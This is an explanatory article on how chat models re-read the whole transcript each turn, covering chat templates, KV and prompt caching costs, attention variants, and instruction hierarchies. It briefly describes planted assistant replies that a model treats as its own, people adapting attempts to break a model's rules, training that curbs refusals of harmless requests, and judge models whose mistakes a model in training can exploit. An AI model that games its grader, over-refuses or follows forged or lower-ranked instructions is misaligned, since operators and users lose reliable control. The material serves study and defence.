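# Why a chat model re-reads the whole conversation on every turn, and which parts of it the model treats as binding

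## What does a chat model receive each time it is asked for a reply?

A chat model is a large language model, a neural network trained on very large amounts of text, that its developer has adapted to answer messages. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are the best known. Each time a reply is due, software around the model puts the whole conversation so far into one sequence of text, and the model computes a continuation of that sequence, which is the reply. The model keeps nothing from one reply to the next, but it seems to remember earlier messages because it receives them again each time. For example, if a user asks for a recipe in grams, the quantities are still in grams three questions later.

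For each reply, the model receives the transcript, the accumulated record of the conversation. The transcript usually includes more than the messages between the user and the model. It tends to open with instructions from the business that runs the application, and it may include documents, search results and notes from earlier conversations. An instruction given in the first minute is a few words near the top of a text that grows with every message. Whether it still affects the replies an hour later depends on what the model computes from that text.

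### Tokens, prediction and frozen weights

Before a model processes text, a program cuts it into tokens, pieces that are often shorter than a word, and gives each a number. Qwen's *Key Concepts*, a guide to the language models of the Chinese company Alibaba, splits the word "tokenization" into "token" and "ization". As a rule of thumb, an English token in these models covers three or four characters, and the full vocabulary has 151,646 tokens. A handful of them, called control tokens, stand for no text and mark structure, such as the start of a message.

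Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer sequence. This goes on until the model produces a control token that means the message is over. If x is the sequence the model receives and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the reply, the probability of that reply is

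P(y₁ … yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

Each factor also depends on the model's weights, the numbers that determine how a sequence turns into probabilities. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed once the model is in service, so a conversation does not change them. Two requests to the same model can therefore differ only in x, in a few settings such as the amount of randomness, and in the random draws. Something from the first message can affect the fifth reply only if it is in x when the model computes that reply. Anthropic's *Context windows*, part of the developer documentation for Claude, compares this text to a "working memory" and contrasts it with the large body of data used to train the model.

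### Roles and the chat template

Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models and the software to run them, explains in *Chat templates* the further step that makes a model converse. Developers first train a base model on a huge quantity of text, then train it further on text in the form of messages. The resulting model still only continues a sequence of tokens, but it has learned that sequences in a certain format continue with a helpful answer.

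A chat template is a fixed format that turns a list of messages into one sequence. Each message has a role, a label for whose it is. The usual roles are "system" for instructions on how the model should behave, "user" for the person asking and "assistant" for the model's own replies. Qwen's template is among the simplest. Each message consists of an opening control token, the name of the role, a line break, the content and a closing control token.

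Templates differ between models, and each model depends heavily on its own. Hugging Face shows two chat models that were built on the same base model but use different markers, and warns that either would perform drastically worse with the wrong ones. OpenAI (2025) published another format for its open gpt-oss models. It has five roles, adding "developer" for the operator's instructions and "tool" for the output of other programs. It also ranks the roles for cases where instructions conflict.

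After the last user message, the software adds the opening of an assistant message and leaves it unfinished, so the most likely continuation is an answer. Without those few tokens, according to Hugging Face, a model may continue the user's message instead.

### A bakery's assistant, turn by turn

Suppose a bakery puts an assistant on its website. The bakery is the operator, the party that builds an application on someone else's model. It writes the system prompt "never quote prices; stay under 50 words", which is about a dozen tokens at four characters per token. A customer then has a three-turn conversation with the assistant, where a turn is one question and its answer. The customer asks for the rye loaf recipe in metric units at turn 1, how much salt goes in at turn 2, and for ounces "from now on", starting with the flour, at turn 3.

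In Qwen's format, the sequence at turn 1 begins with a start marker, the word "system", the bakery's two rules and an end marker. The next message has the same form, with the word "user" and the customer's request. The sequence ends with a start marker and the word "assistant", and the model continues from there. The table shows the requests for all three turns. Each row is one message between its start and end markers, and each column, read from top to bottom, is the sequence for that turn.

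| Role | Content | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| system | never quote prices; stay under 50 words | received | received | received |
| user | wants the rye recipe, in metric units | received | received | received |
| assistant | the recipe, with 500 g of flour | generated | received | received |
| user | asks about the salt | | received | received |
| assistant | 10 g | | generated | received |
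| user | wants ounces from now on, flour first | | | received |
| assistant | 17.6 oz | | | generated |

The model receives the bakery's rules three times, although the bakery wrote them only once. The other messages in the table are also sent again on later turns, including the model's own replies. At turn t, the sequence contains 2t messages: the system prompt, t messages from the customer and t − 1 earlier replies. In an example from Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a request containing only a greeting to Claude counts as 12 input tokens. The follow-up request, which contains the greeting, Claude's one-word answer and a new question, counts as 30.

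In the last column, the customer switches to ounces, but the model still receives the earlier request for metric units, word for word, along with two replies in grams. The template has no way to mark a message as out of date, so the model has to infer from the wording and order that the later request replaces the earlier one, as a person reading the transcript for the first time would.

### What else is in the sequence

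The customer sees only part of this text. If the bakery lets its assistant look up stock, the text must also describe the lookup tool, a program that the model can request the software to run. Qwen's template puts tool descriptions in the system message, the model's request to run a tool in an assistant message, and the result in a special kind of user message. Claude also receives tool results in a user message, as the stock-price example in Anthropic's *Count tokens in a Message* shows, while gpt-oss gives them their own role. If a lookup returns "rye loaf, 6 left, £4.20", the text then contains both a price and the rule against quoting prices.

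The company that supplies the model may also add text that neither the operator nor the user writes. In the format that OpenAI published for gpt-oss, the system message contains the model's maker, its knowledge cutoff, the current date and the level of reasoning effort to use. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic inserted the size of the token budget into the system prompt and added a note of how much remained after every tool call.

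An assistant with a memory feature can know things from last month's chats because the feature supplies them to the model as text. Since April 2024, ChatGPT users have been able to ask it to save a fact for later chats. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, an announcement from 2026, describes a background process that goes through many past conversations, writes up what seems worth keeping and supplies it as context to new ones. The process can also revise an entry as time passes, so that a trip planned for July becomes a trip taken in July. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* compares the feature to custom instructions and says relevant information from old chats "may be added to new ones".

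Products differ in when they add text from earlier conversations. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, observed in 2025 that ChatGPT put details of previous conversations at the start of every new one. Claude had two tools for searching old chats, so the text arrived partway through the conversation as a tool result. Willison preferred this design because users could see when Claude called the tools. Users cannot always tell what was added. ChatGPT may list sources it used to personalise an answer, but OpenAI cautions that the list may leave out some factors.

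All of it has to fit into the context window, the largest number of tokens a model can handle in one request. Anthropic counts the system prompt, every message, images, documents, tool results, tool definitions and the reply the model is about to write towards the limit. Any reasoning the model writes before its answer also counts, although models differ in whether that reasoning is included in later turns. Most current Claude models have a window of a million tokens, which is about three to four million characters of English by Qwen's rule of thumb, and older ones have 200,000 tokens. The bakery's customer will never get near that limit, but a programmer who has an assistant read through a large body of code may reach it in an afternoon. If the input alone is too long, Anthropic's service returns an error, and some chat applications avoid this by dropping the oldest messages first.

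### Who keeps the transcript

Engineers call a system stateless when it keeps nothing from one request to the next, so each request must include everything the system needs. A model with frozen weights is stateless, so something outside the model has to keep the transcript.

The client is the program that sends the requests, which in the example is the bakery's website. By default, Anthropic requires developers to send the full history every time. The client adds each reply to its list of messages, then adds the customer's next question and sends the whole list. OpenAI likewise describes each request as "independent and stateless" in its guide to conversation state.

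The other is the provider's server. With OpenAI's `previous_response_id`, the client sends only the new message and the identifier of the last response, and the server looks up the rest. OpenAI stores responses for 30 days by default, and longer if the developer attaches them to a lasting conversation object. Anthropic is testing a similar feature called message threads, in which a thread expires five minutes after its last request.

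This interface, which OpenAI calls "stateful", keeps the conversation state in storage outside the model. The earlier text still goes into the model again on each turn, so OpenAI bills every earlier input token in the chain as input. The client has less to track and upload, but the model gets the same sequence as before, though caching can spare it part of the computation.

Users of chat applications see the effect of this re-reading in their usage limits. In early 2025, Anthropic's *About Claude Pro usage* told subscribers to expect around 45 messages every five hours if their conversations were short. With a copy of *The Great Gatsby* attached, they might get 15, because Claude "re-reads" the entire conversation, including the book, with each message.

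### Replies the model never wrote

If a model's only access to its own past is a transcript that others keep, they can change that transcript. Anthropic says that earlier assistant messages "don't have to come from Claude" and that developers may write them. A developer might do this to show the model a sample answer in the right style. Newer Claude models don't accept a prefill, which is an unfinished assistant message at the end of the request for the model to complete, but they still accept invented replies earlier in the conversation.

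Suppose a bug or a prank causes the bakery's website to insert an assistant message at turn 2 that gives the price of the loaf as £4.20. At turn 3, the model receives a transcript in which it has already broken the rule on prices, and it has no record of its own to check the transcript against. The format identifies a message's author only by its role label, which here is "assistant", so for most purposes the model treats the message as something it wrote.

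However, the wording itself carries traces of its author, and large chat models respond to them. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, gave five chat models answers to the same 20 prompts, some written by the model in question and some by the other four. They measured how widely each model spread its probabilities over possible next tokens, and each was more certain when the text was its own. The effect was practically absent in the smallest models they tried, grew with size, and did not appear in a base model without chat training. Models are less reliable at saying that a passage is not theirs. When Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked Claude Opus 4.5 directly, it flagged only 9 to 35% of planted passages that argued against its usual preferences, with no false alarms, although more elaborate questioning raised the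 rate considerably.

### Binding instructions

By turn 3, the bakery's transcript contains four instructions: no prices, under 50 words, metric units, and ounces from now on. An instruction is binding if the model should still follow it at a later turn, even when other text conflicts with it. The two rules in the system prompt are binding because the bakery meant them for the whole conversation and has not withdrawn them. The request for metric units was binding at turn 2, when the customer asked about salt without mentioning units, but the request for ounces replaced it at turn 3. That request remains binding, so the customer should not have to repeat it at turn 4.

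This is a judgement about which instruction should prevail, based on what the operator and the user meant and on the model developer's rules for conflicts between them. Only observation can show which instruction actually shapes the reply. The model computes its probabilities from the entire sequence, including "grams" in an old reply as well as "ounces" in the latest request, and the format has no separate mechanism that makes the reply follow the binding instruction. If the assistant answers in grams at turn 4, the customer's instruction was still binding, but the model did not follow it.

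A reply can comply with a rule without the rule being the reason. Suppose the assistant's tenth reply is 30 words long, which complies with the bakery's rule. The previous nine replies were also short, and the model might well have continued that pattern without the rule. To find out, someone would have to remove the rule and see whether the replies get longer.

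## Why is the whole conversation processed again, and what does caching save?

The probability of each token yₜ in a reply depends on the whole transcript x and on the reply's earlier tokens, so the model needs the contents of the transcript in some form each time it produces a token. That form can be a fixed-size summary that the model updates as the conversation goes on, and some models work partly this way. But most chat models are transformers, neural networks in which a new token can draw directly on earlier ones. Continuing a long conversation therefore takes a lot of computation, so providers store intermediate results between requests and charge much less for text they have already processed.

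### How attention works

A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers that revise it. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers. Most of each layer processes each token's vector separately. Attention is the only step that moves information between tokens, so it is how an instruction at the top of a transcript, such as "never quote prices", can affect a word at the bottom.

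Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer and defined attention as

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The layer multiplies each token's vector by three matrices of weights to produce three new vectors, called the query, key and value. Q, K and V are tables of these vectors with one row per token, Kᵀ is K with its rows and columns swapped, and d is the number of entries in a query or key. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201*, a guide for developers, explains the three vectors with the phrase "she sat by the river bank". The query of "bank" represents what that token needs from its context, and the key of "river" represents what "river" is about. This query and key match well, so the value of "river" contributes to the vector for "bank" and moves its meaning towards water and away from money.

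The product QKᵀ contains a score for every pair of tokens, which is the dot product of one token's query with the other's key. The layer divides the scores by √d because dot products of long vectors tend to be large. If the vectors' entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance d, and such widely spread scores would make training difficult. Softmax then turns each query's scores into positive weights that add up to 1 by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results. Multiplying these weights by V gives a weighted average of the values.

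Suppose d is 4 and a token's query has dot products of 4, 2 and 0 with three keys. Dividing by √4 gives 2, 1 and 0, and softmax turns these into weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The token's new vector then takes about two thirds of its incoming information from the first token. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, compares this to a memory that finds entries by their content. One step connects any two positions, so distance alone doesn't prevent a token from using information from another. But the weights add up to 1 however long the text is, which may be one reason early instructions lose influence. Each layer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel with different weight matrices.

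Chat models add a causal mask. Before the softmax, the layer sets the score to −∞ wherever the key's token comes after the query's, which makes that weight zero. During training, the model predicts the next token at every position of a text at once, so without the mask it could copy the answer. With the mask, the output at position i depends only on the inputs at positions 1 to i, as *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) states formally.

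Nothing later in a conversation can therefore change the keys and values of an earlier token. When the bakery's customer asks for ounces at turn 3, the numbers that represent "metric units" from turn 1 stay the same. Neither the network nor the chat template can go back and mark the old request as out of date. The new request has to override the old one in the processing of later tokens, whose queries match against both requests.

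### Prefill and generation

A server handles a request in two phases (Li, Wang and Chen, *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, 2026). In the first, called prefill, the model processes all the input tokens in parallel. Each layer computes queries, keys and values for every token and stores the keys and values in the KV cache. The output at the last position gives the probabilities for the first token of the reply. With n input tokens, each attention head compares n(n + 1)/2 query-key pairs, which is about half a million for 1,000 tokens and 50 million for 10,000.

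In the second phase, generation, which engineers call decoding, the model processes one token per step. In each layer, it computes that token's query, key and value, compares the query with all the stored keys, averages the stored values and adds the new key and value to the cache. It doesn't need to store old queries, because a query only affects the output at its own position. The attention computation for each generated token therefore grows in proportion to the length of the text, while for prefill it grows with the square of the length.

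*PrefillShare* (2026) writes prefill and generation as one function, F. It takes new tokens and an existing cache, and returns the next token and the additions to the cache. Prefill is F(x, ∅), where ∅ is an empty cache. A generation step is F(yₜ₋₁, C), where C contains the keys and values of all tokens before yₜ₋₁.

The cache saves computation but takes up a great deal of memory. According to Li and colleagues, its size in bytes is

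2 × L × H × D × S × b

where L is the number of layers, H the number of key-value heads, D the length of each key and value, S the number of tokens in the text, and b the number of bytes per stored number. The 2 is there because keys and values take separate space. For a model of the size of Llama 3.1 70B, with L = 80, H = 8, D = 128 and b = 2, this comes to 320 KiB per token. A text of 128,000 tokens takes about 40 GiB, which is as much memory as some data-centre processors have in total.

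With full attention, the hardware must read the whole cache to generate each token. A reply of T tokens after an input of S tokens requires TS + T(T − 1)/2 reads of stored positions. For an input of 128,000 tokens and an output of 32,000, Li and colleagues estimate about 1.5 petabytes of memory traffic. Generation speed therefore tends to depend on memory speed, while prefill speed tends to depend on how fast the processor can multiply.

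### Whether the model really re-reads the conversation

Whether Claude literally "re-reads" the conversation, in Anthropic's words, depends on whether the server keeps the KV cache after finishing a reply.

If the server deletes the cache, the next request starts with F(x, ∅) again. The model then literally re-reads the conversation, recomputing the keys and values of every token in the transcript, including those of its own earlier replies, and getting the same numbers as before.

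If the server keeps the cache, it can run F on the new tokens only, with the stored keys and values as the second argument. *Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage* (2026) calls this an append prefill, and treats the first request of a session as one with a history of length zero. The model doesn't process the old tokens again, but the hardware does read their stored keys and values again. Under full attention, the model still compares each new token's query with each old token's key in every layer, so the old text can affect the reply as much as it would after a full recomputation.

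*Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) uses a short conversation about the capital of France, its population and then Germany to illustrate what caching saves. The three requests contain 3, 6 and 11 tokens in a simplified count. The model processes all 20 tokens without a stored cache but only 8 with one, because it has already processed the other 12.

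The imbalance is much larger in real conversations. The same paper measured ShareGPT, a collection of 90,000 conversations with ChatGPT. Half of the turns added fewer than 20 new tokens, and half had more than 3,200 tokens of history. Old tokens outnumbered new ones by more than 100 to 1 in half of the turns, and by more than 1,000 to 1 in a fifth. Without stored caches, almost all of a server's work would be reprocessing old tokens.

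Caches stored between turns soon fill the fast memory next to the processor. Servers can move them to ordinary memory, but bringing them back takes time. For a document of 65,000 tokens and a question of 32, by the paper's calculation, a very large Llama model would need about half a second to load the document's cache and 13 milliseconds to process the question. Loading the cache is still much faster than processing the document again, which would take about 26 seconds at the same speed as the question.

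### Prompt caching

Providers offer this commercially as prompt caching. They keep the KV cache of a request for a while, and if a later request begins with the same text, called the prefix, the model starts from the stored keys and values.

According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, every request to Claude contains tool definitions first, then the system prompt, then the messages. The developer marks a point up to which the server should save its work, or lets the server move that point to the end of the conversation on each turn. The server stores a cache entry there under a hash, a kind of fingerprint of all the text so far. On the next request, it computes the hash at the new marked point and then at earlier positions, up to 20 in all, until it finds a stored entry. The model processes only what comes after that position.

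The prefix has to match exactly. A developer who puts the current time at the top of the system prompt gets no benefit, because the prefix is different on every request. Changing a tool definition invalidates the whole cache because tools come first, while changing the system prompt leaves only the tools' part usable. Anthropic also warns users of Claude Code, its programming assistant, that switching models mid-session means processing the whole history again. The other model has different weights, so it needs different keys and values for the same text.

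Changing one word early in the conversation affects the stored entries for every later token, because each layer computes its keys and values from the output of the layer below. Suppose that at turn 40 the bakery edits its rule from "never quote prices" to "rarely quote prices". In the first layer, only that word's key and value change. Every later token attends to that word, though, so the first layer's output changes for all of them. The second layer computes its keys and values from that output, so its stored entries are wrong for every token after the edit, as are those in all the layers above. The server can keep the entries for tokens before the edited word but has to recompute the rest, which in this case is nearly the whole conversation. Applications that need to change an instruction midway therefore have a financial reason to append a new message instead of editing the old one.

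Providers also delete cache entries after a time. Anthropic's last five minutes by default, and each use restarts the five minutes at no charge. The time is counted from the start of a request, so if a reply takes four minutes to generate, the user has about one minute to answer before the entry expires. Writing an entry that lasts an hour costs more. For its models from GPT-5.6 onwards, OpenAI keeps entries for at least 30 minutes, or 12 hours at a higher price.

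Caching requires at least 512 tokens for the newest Claude models and 1,024 for OpenAI's, so the bakery's three-turn conversation would probably be too short. Anthropic never shares a cache between organisations, even if they send identical text. OpenAI's advice to developers points to a reason for such separation. With a shared cache, someone could submit guesses and learn from a cache hit that another user had sent the same text.

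Users notice caching mainly as a shorter wait before the first word. In 2,300 test runs, OpenAI found that caching made the first token arrive 7% sooner for prompts of 1,024 tokens and 67% sooner for prompts above 150,000 tokens.

Cached tokens count towards the context window like any others, according to Anthropic, so caching does not free any space. Anthropic also says that caching does not change the reply, as one would expect if the cached keys and values are the same numbers the model would otherwise recompute. Caching therefore does not affect which instruction shapes the reply, except through the habits it encourages in developers.

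### What a fifty-turn conversation costs

Suppose the bakery expands its system prompt to 2,000 tokens and moves its assistant to Claude Fable 5.2. A wholesale customer has 50 exchanges with it, each with a 200-token question and an 800-token reply. For this model, Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens of ordinary input, $10 per million written to the five-minute cache, $0.20 per million read from the cache, and $40 per million tokens of output.

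At turn t, the input consists of the system prompt, t questions and t − 1 earlier replies, which makes

2,000 + 200t + 800(t − 1) = 1,200 + 1,000t

tokens. The first request has 2,200 tokens and the fiftieth has 51,200. The sum over all 50 turns is 50 × 1,200 + 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 60,000 + 1,275,000 = 1,335,000 tokens. At $8 per million, that costs $10.68.

With caching, the server writes each token to the cache once and reads it on every later turn. It writes 2,200 tokens at turn 1 and 1,000 at each of the other 49 turns, because each turn adds the previous reply and a new question. Writing these 51,200 tokens costs $0.51. The remaining 1,283,800 input tokens are cache reads and cost $0.26, bringing the input total to $0.77. The replies add up to 40,000 tokens and cost $1.60 with or without caching. The whole conversation costs $12.28 without caching and $2.37 with it.

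For a system prompt of s tokens, questions of u tokens and replies of r tokens, the total input after n turns is

ns + u × n(n + 1)/2 + r × n(n − 1)/2

Every message is part of the input on every later turn, so the two n² terms make up most of the total once the conversation is long. Doubling the number of turns then roughly quadruples the total, as the table shows for the same bakery.

| Turns | Input tokens in total | Input cost, no caching | Input cost, caching | Output cost |
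|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67,000 | $0.54 | $0.12 | $0.32 |
| 50 | 1,335,000 | $10.68 | $0.77 | $1.60 |
| 100 | 5,170,000 | $41.36 | $2.03 | $3.20 |

With caching, the total cost of cache reads still grows with the square of the number of turns, but reads are billed at a fortieth of the ordinary price, so it takes about 100 turns for them to cost as much as the writes. None of these conversations comes near the limit of the context window. At turn 100, the text including the reply is about 102,000 tokens long, a tenth of that limit.

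Caching also saves computation. Without it, prefill compares all pairs of tokens again on each turn, so the total number of comparisons grows with the cube of the number of turns. Over the 50 turns, each attention head in a full-attention model would make about 24 billion comparisons. With caching, it would compare each pair only once, for a total of 1.35 billion.

These figures assume that the customer always replies within five minutes. If the customer takes a lunch break before the last question, the cache expires and the server has to write all 51,200 tokens again, which costs $0.51 for a turn whose input would otherwise have cost $0.02. An edit at the top of the system prompt would have the same effect. If the customer took a break before every question, the input would cost $13.35 with caching, which is more than it would cost without caching. In that case the bakery could use the one-hour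 cache, which costs $16 per million tokens to write and would bring the input cost down to $1.08.

The discount for cached input has grown. When OpenAI introduced prompt caching for GPT-4o, cached input cost half as much as ordinary input. It now costs a tenth as much on most of OpenAI's recent models, a twentieth on GPT-6.2 Astra, and a fortieth on Claude Fable 5.2.

### Models that do not attend to everything

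Caching avoids repeated work, but the cache still grows with every token, and under full attention each new token has to go through all of it. Researchers have tried to reduce both the memory and the computation this takes by limiting what a token can attend to or by replacing attention altogether. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) surveys these designs according to what each one stores about the past and which parts of it a new token can use.

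The simplest approach is sliding-window attention, in which a token attends only to the most recent w tokens. Computation and memory per token stop growing once the text is longer than w tokens. Everything in the window remains available in full, but older text can only have an indirect effect, through tokens in the window that have absorbed information from earlier ones. Each layer extends this indirect reach back by about w positions. Vaswani and colleagues considered this option in 2017 and noted that it lengthens the path between distant tokens.

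One of the open MiMo models has 39 layers with windows of 128 tokens. Together, those layers could carry information across at most about 5,000 tokens, so by the sixth turn of the wholesale customer's conversation, the bakery's rules would be out of their reach. The model also has nine layers with full attention, which let it handle longer texts.

Sparse attention keeps the keys and values of all tokens but uses only some of them at each step. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version developed for the Chinese company MiniMax, which divides the text into blocks of 128 tokens. A small additional network, the index, scores the earlier tokens using little compute and ranks each block by its highest-scoring token. The model then applies ordinary attention to 16 selected blocks, always including the current one. A new token therefore attends to at most 2,048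 tokens, or about 0.2% of a million-token text.

The index still has to scan the whole text, so the cost still grows with the square of the length, but with a much smaller constant. To test the method, Lai and colleagues trained a 109-billion-parameter model from scratch on three trillion tokens and compared it with a version that used full attention. The two performed about equally on benchmarks. At a million tokens, the sparse version used 28.4 times less attention computation per token and generated text 7.6 times as fast.

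For each token in each layer, a sparse model loses whatever the index leaves out. If the block with "never quote prices" is not among the 16 selected, the rule has no direct effect on that token in that layer, although other layers and other groups of heads make their own selections. Equal benchmark scores suggest that the index usually finds what matters, but they don't measure how often it misses a one-line rule. The engineers observed that nearly every query tends to select one particular block near the start of the text. The model can therefore still use that block, though its output may not depend much on it.

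Sparse designs can also store less. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on a model from another Chinese company, describes layers that merge the keys and values of several neighbouring tokens into one entry and then select among the merged entries. Merging blurs the differences between tokens in a group, so DeepSeek combines it with a sliding window that keeps recent tokens separate. In the successor model, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), several layers share entries, and the part of the cache that grows with the text takes 890 bytes per token. A million tokens need less than a gigabyte, compared with more than 300 for a model like Llama 3.1 70B. The newer DeepSeek model's computation per generated token rises by only a quarter as the text grows from 4,000 tokens to a million.

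Linear attention and state-space models go further and store no individual tokens. They are recurrent, which means that they carry information forward in a state of fixed size and update it with each new token. In the simplest form of linear attention, the state is a matrix S, and a token with key k, value v and query q changes it and reads from it as follows:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ, outputₜ = Sₜᵀqₜ

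The output is again a sum of values, each multiplied by how well its key matches the query. Without the softmax, the model can add everything up in advance and store it in a matrix. But a matrix for keys of length d can keep at most d of them fully separate, and beyond that the stored values start to mix. Newer versions can overwrite or fade old content to make room. State-space models such as Mamba use a similar scheme, derived from the mathematics of systems that change over time.

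With a purely recurrent model, a server could save the state after each turn and continue from there, without the transcript or a growing cache. Each token would take the same amount of computation at turn 50 as at turn 1. But the state would have to contain everything a later question might require. If the customer asked at turn 50 for the exact wording of something from turn 2, the model could not look it up, and it could follow the bakery's rules only as far as the state had preserved them. Tan and colleagues identify this as the main weakness of both families.

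Developers have therefore mostly built hybrids, which combine a few layers of full or sparse attention with many layers that use fewer computing resources. Machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* documents the designs of open models as they appear. The table lists some from autumn 2026.

| Model | Layers with access to the whole text | Other layers |
|---|---|---|
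| Meta, 816 billion parameters | 16 with full attention | 46 with a sliding window |
| NVIDIA, 120 billion parameters | 8 with full attention | 40 state-space (Mamba-2) |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 24 with sparse attention | 69 with linear attention |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 38 with sparse attention and a sliding window | 2 with a sliding window only |
| Mistral, 1 trillion parameters | 72 with sparse attention | none |

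All the models in the table have layers that can retrieve individual pieces of the text from any distance. Tan and colleagues found the same among 11 of the best-performing open models in September 2026. They caution that their comparison shows which designs developers have adopted but cannot prove that a particular kind of attention makes a model better. Closed models are harder to judge because their developers rarely publish such details.

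MiniMax has tried several approaches in turn, which allows a more direct comparison. It first built a hybrid with linear attention. *LLM Architecture Evolution*, by the blogger jianyuh (2025), records that the company went back to full attention in every layer for MiniMax-M2. For M3, it adopted sparse attention. However, Kimi Linear, an experimental hybrid from 2025 with three linear layers for each attention layer, matched the performance of a version with attention in every layer. The evidence is against giving up direct access to the text entirely, but a model may need it in only a minority of its layers.

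Full attention has remained in use largely because nobody can know in advance which part of a conversation a later question will depend on, and full attention keeps every token and uses all of them. Existing software and processors also handle it best, and the computation is manageable for texts of ordinary length. As late as October 2026, Raschka lists a new 33-billion-parameter programming model whose 52 layers all use full attention, with a context window of half a million tokens. Among the largest open models, sparse attention has been replacing it. Kimi K3, for example, had 24 full-attention layers, and its developers converted all of them to sparse attention for K3.1 Pro. Each of those layers now selects up to 2,048 tokens at a time from a text of up to a million.

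## Which instructions is a model meant to treat as binding, and does it?

Under full attention, the model can draw on every instruction in the transcript when it generates a new token, from "never quote prices" at the top to a customer's demand for a price at the bottom. The attention formula has no term for authority, so it applies the same way to text from the bakery, the customer and a stock lookup. The bakery's rule prevails only if the model has learned in training to prioritize text in some roles over others.

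A model can learn to identify the source of an instruction from the role names in the chat template. For example, the tokens of "never quote prices" can attend to the word "system" just before them, and later tokens can then pick up both the rule and its source. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) mentions a design that makes the source more explicit by adding a learned vector for it to every token. Even with such labels, training has to teach the model what to do when instructions from different sources conflict.

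### Ranking the sources

An instruction hierarchy is a ranking of message sources that determines whose instruction prevails in a conflict. Wallace and colleagues introduced the idea in 2024. They ranked system messages first, then user messages, then tool messages, according to *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026). If the system message forbids the model to reveal a PIN and the user asks for it, the model should refuse. Wallace and colleagues trained models to follow the higher-ranked instruction using a synthetic dataset of such conflicts, which they did not release. OpenAI has since added a developer role between system and user.

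Guo and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, express the ranking as a procedure for narrowing down the acceptable replies. Let B₀ be the set of all possible replies and Cᵢ the set of replies that satisfy the instructions of the i-th role, counting from the highest. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one reply is in both sets, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

The bakery's system prompt requires replies to be under 50 words and contain no price. If the customer asks for the salt in ounces, the model should give it in ounces while keeping to those limits. If the customer demands a price, the bakery's limits still apply, so the model should not give one, but it might suggest phoning the shop.

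Taken literally, the formula makes the model ignore too much. If a customer asks about the salt and the price in one message, no reply can satisfy both the whole message and the bakery's instructions, so the model would leave the salt question unanswered too. Guo and colleagues intend the model to ignore only the conflicting instruction, so the rule has to be applied to each instruction separately. The formula also can't settle conflicts between instructions from the same role. The customer's requests for metric units and for ounces can't both be satisfied by a reply in a single unit, and choosing between them requires a rule based on when each request was made.

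### Training a model on conflicts

A model that breaks the hierarchy can look just like one that is bad at following instructions. If the bakery's assistant writes 60 words, it may have followed a customer's request for more detail, or it may have miscounted. IH-Challenge, the training dataset that Guo and colleagues published in March 2026, therefore consists of tasks that are easy apart from the conflict. The higher-ranked message might require the reply to contain the word "kiwi" or to be valid JSON, a common data format. Harder tasks combine up to six such requirements.

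Each task comes with a short Python program that grades the reply. This avoids relying on another language model as the judge, which would make mistakes that a model in training can learn to exploit. The program only has to check the higher-ranked requirement, so the grade is valid whatever the lower-ranked message contains. Guo and colleagues left out conflicts that a program can't grade objectively, such as most attempts to get dangerous information out of a model.

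A model could also score well by refusing whenever a password comes up. To prevent this, some tasks contain harmless requests that merely look forbidden. In one, the higher-ranked message includes the password and a note that it is not confidential, so refusing counts as a failure.

A language model drafts the tasks, along with sample replies that should pass or fail. Guo and colleagues discard tasks whose grading program misjudges the samples and review the rest by hand. The tasks don't yet include the conflicting message, which a second language model writes during training. It tests drafts on the model being trained and revises them based on the grades. The model being trained then answers the final version several times, and reinforcement learning adjusts its weights to make the passing replies more likely. Because the second model always tests its drafts on the latest version of the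 model being trained, the conflicts get harder as training goes on.

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini, a smaller OpenAI model from 2025, in this way. The table shows some of their results.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 tests of the hierarchy | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| People trying to break the rules and adapting their attempts | 63.8% | 88.2% |
| Conflicts between system and user | 84% | 95% |
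| Conflicts between developer and user | 83% | 95% |
| Conflicts between system and developer | 86% | 86% |
| Harmless requests that look forbidden | 79% | 100% |
| Chat replies preferred to those of an older model, o1 | 71% | 66% |

The gains carried over to tasks unlike those in the dataset. When the system prompt contained a safety policy, the share of unsafe replies fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, and the model remained as helpful as before. Scores on science and mathematics questions barely changed. The training did not help with conflicts between system and developer messages, and ordinary chat replies became slightly less popular. Determined people still succeeded in almost 12% of cases.

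### OpenAI's published rules

Before training a model to resolve conflicts between instructions, a developer has to decide which instructions should take priority. OpenAI publishes its decisions in the Model Spec, a description of how its models should behave. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) assigns every instruction a level of authority. The table lists the levels from highest to lowest, with examples from the bakery.

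| Level | Where instructions at this level come from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | the Model Spec only | no help with making a bomb |
| System | the Model Spec and OpenAI's system messages | extra safeguards for customers under 18 |
| Developer | the operator's messages and some defaults in the Model Spec | no prices; under 50 words |
| User | the user's messages and some defaults in the Model Spec | metric units; ounces from now on |
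| Guideline | weaker defaults in the Model Spec | avoid swearing |
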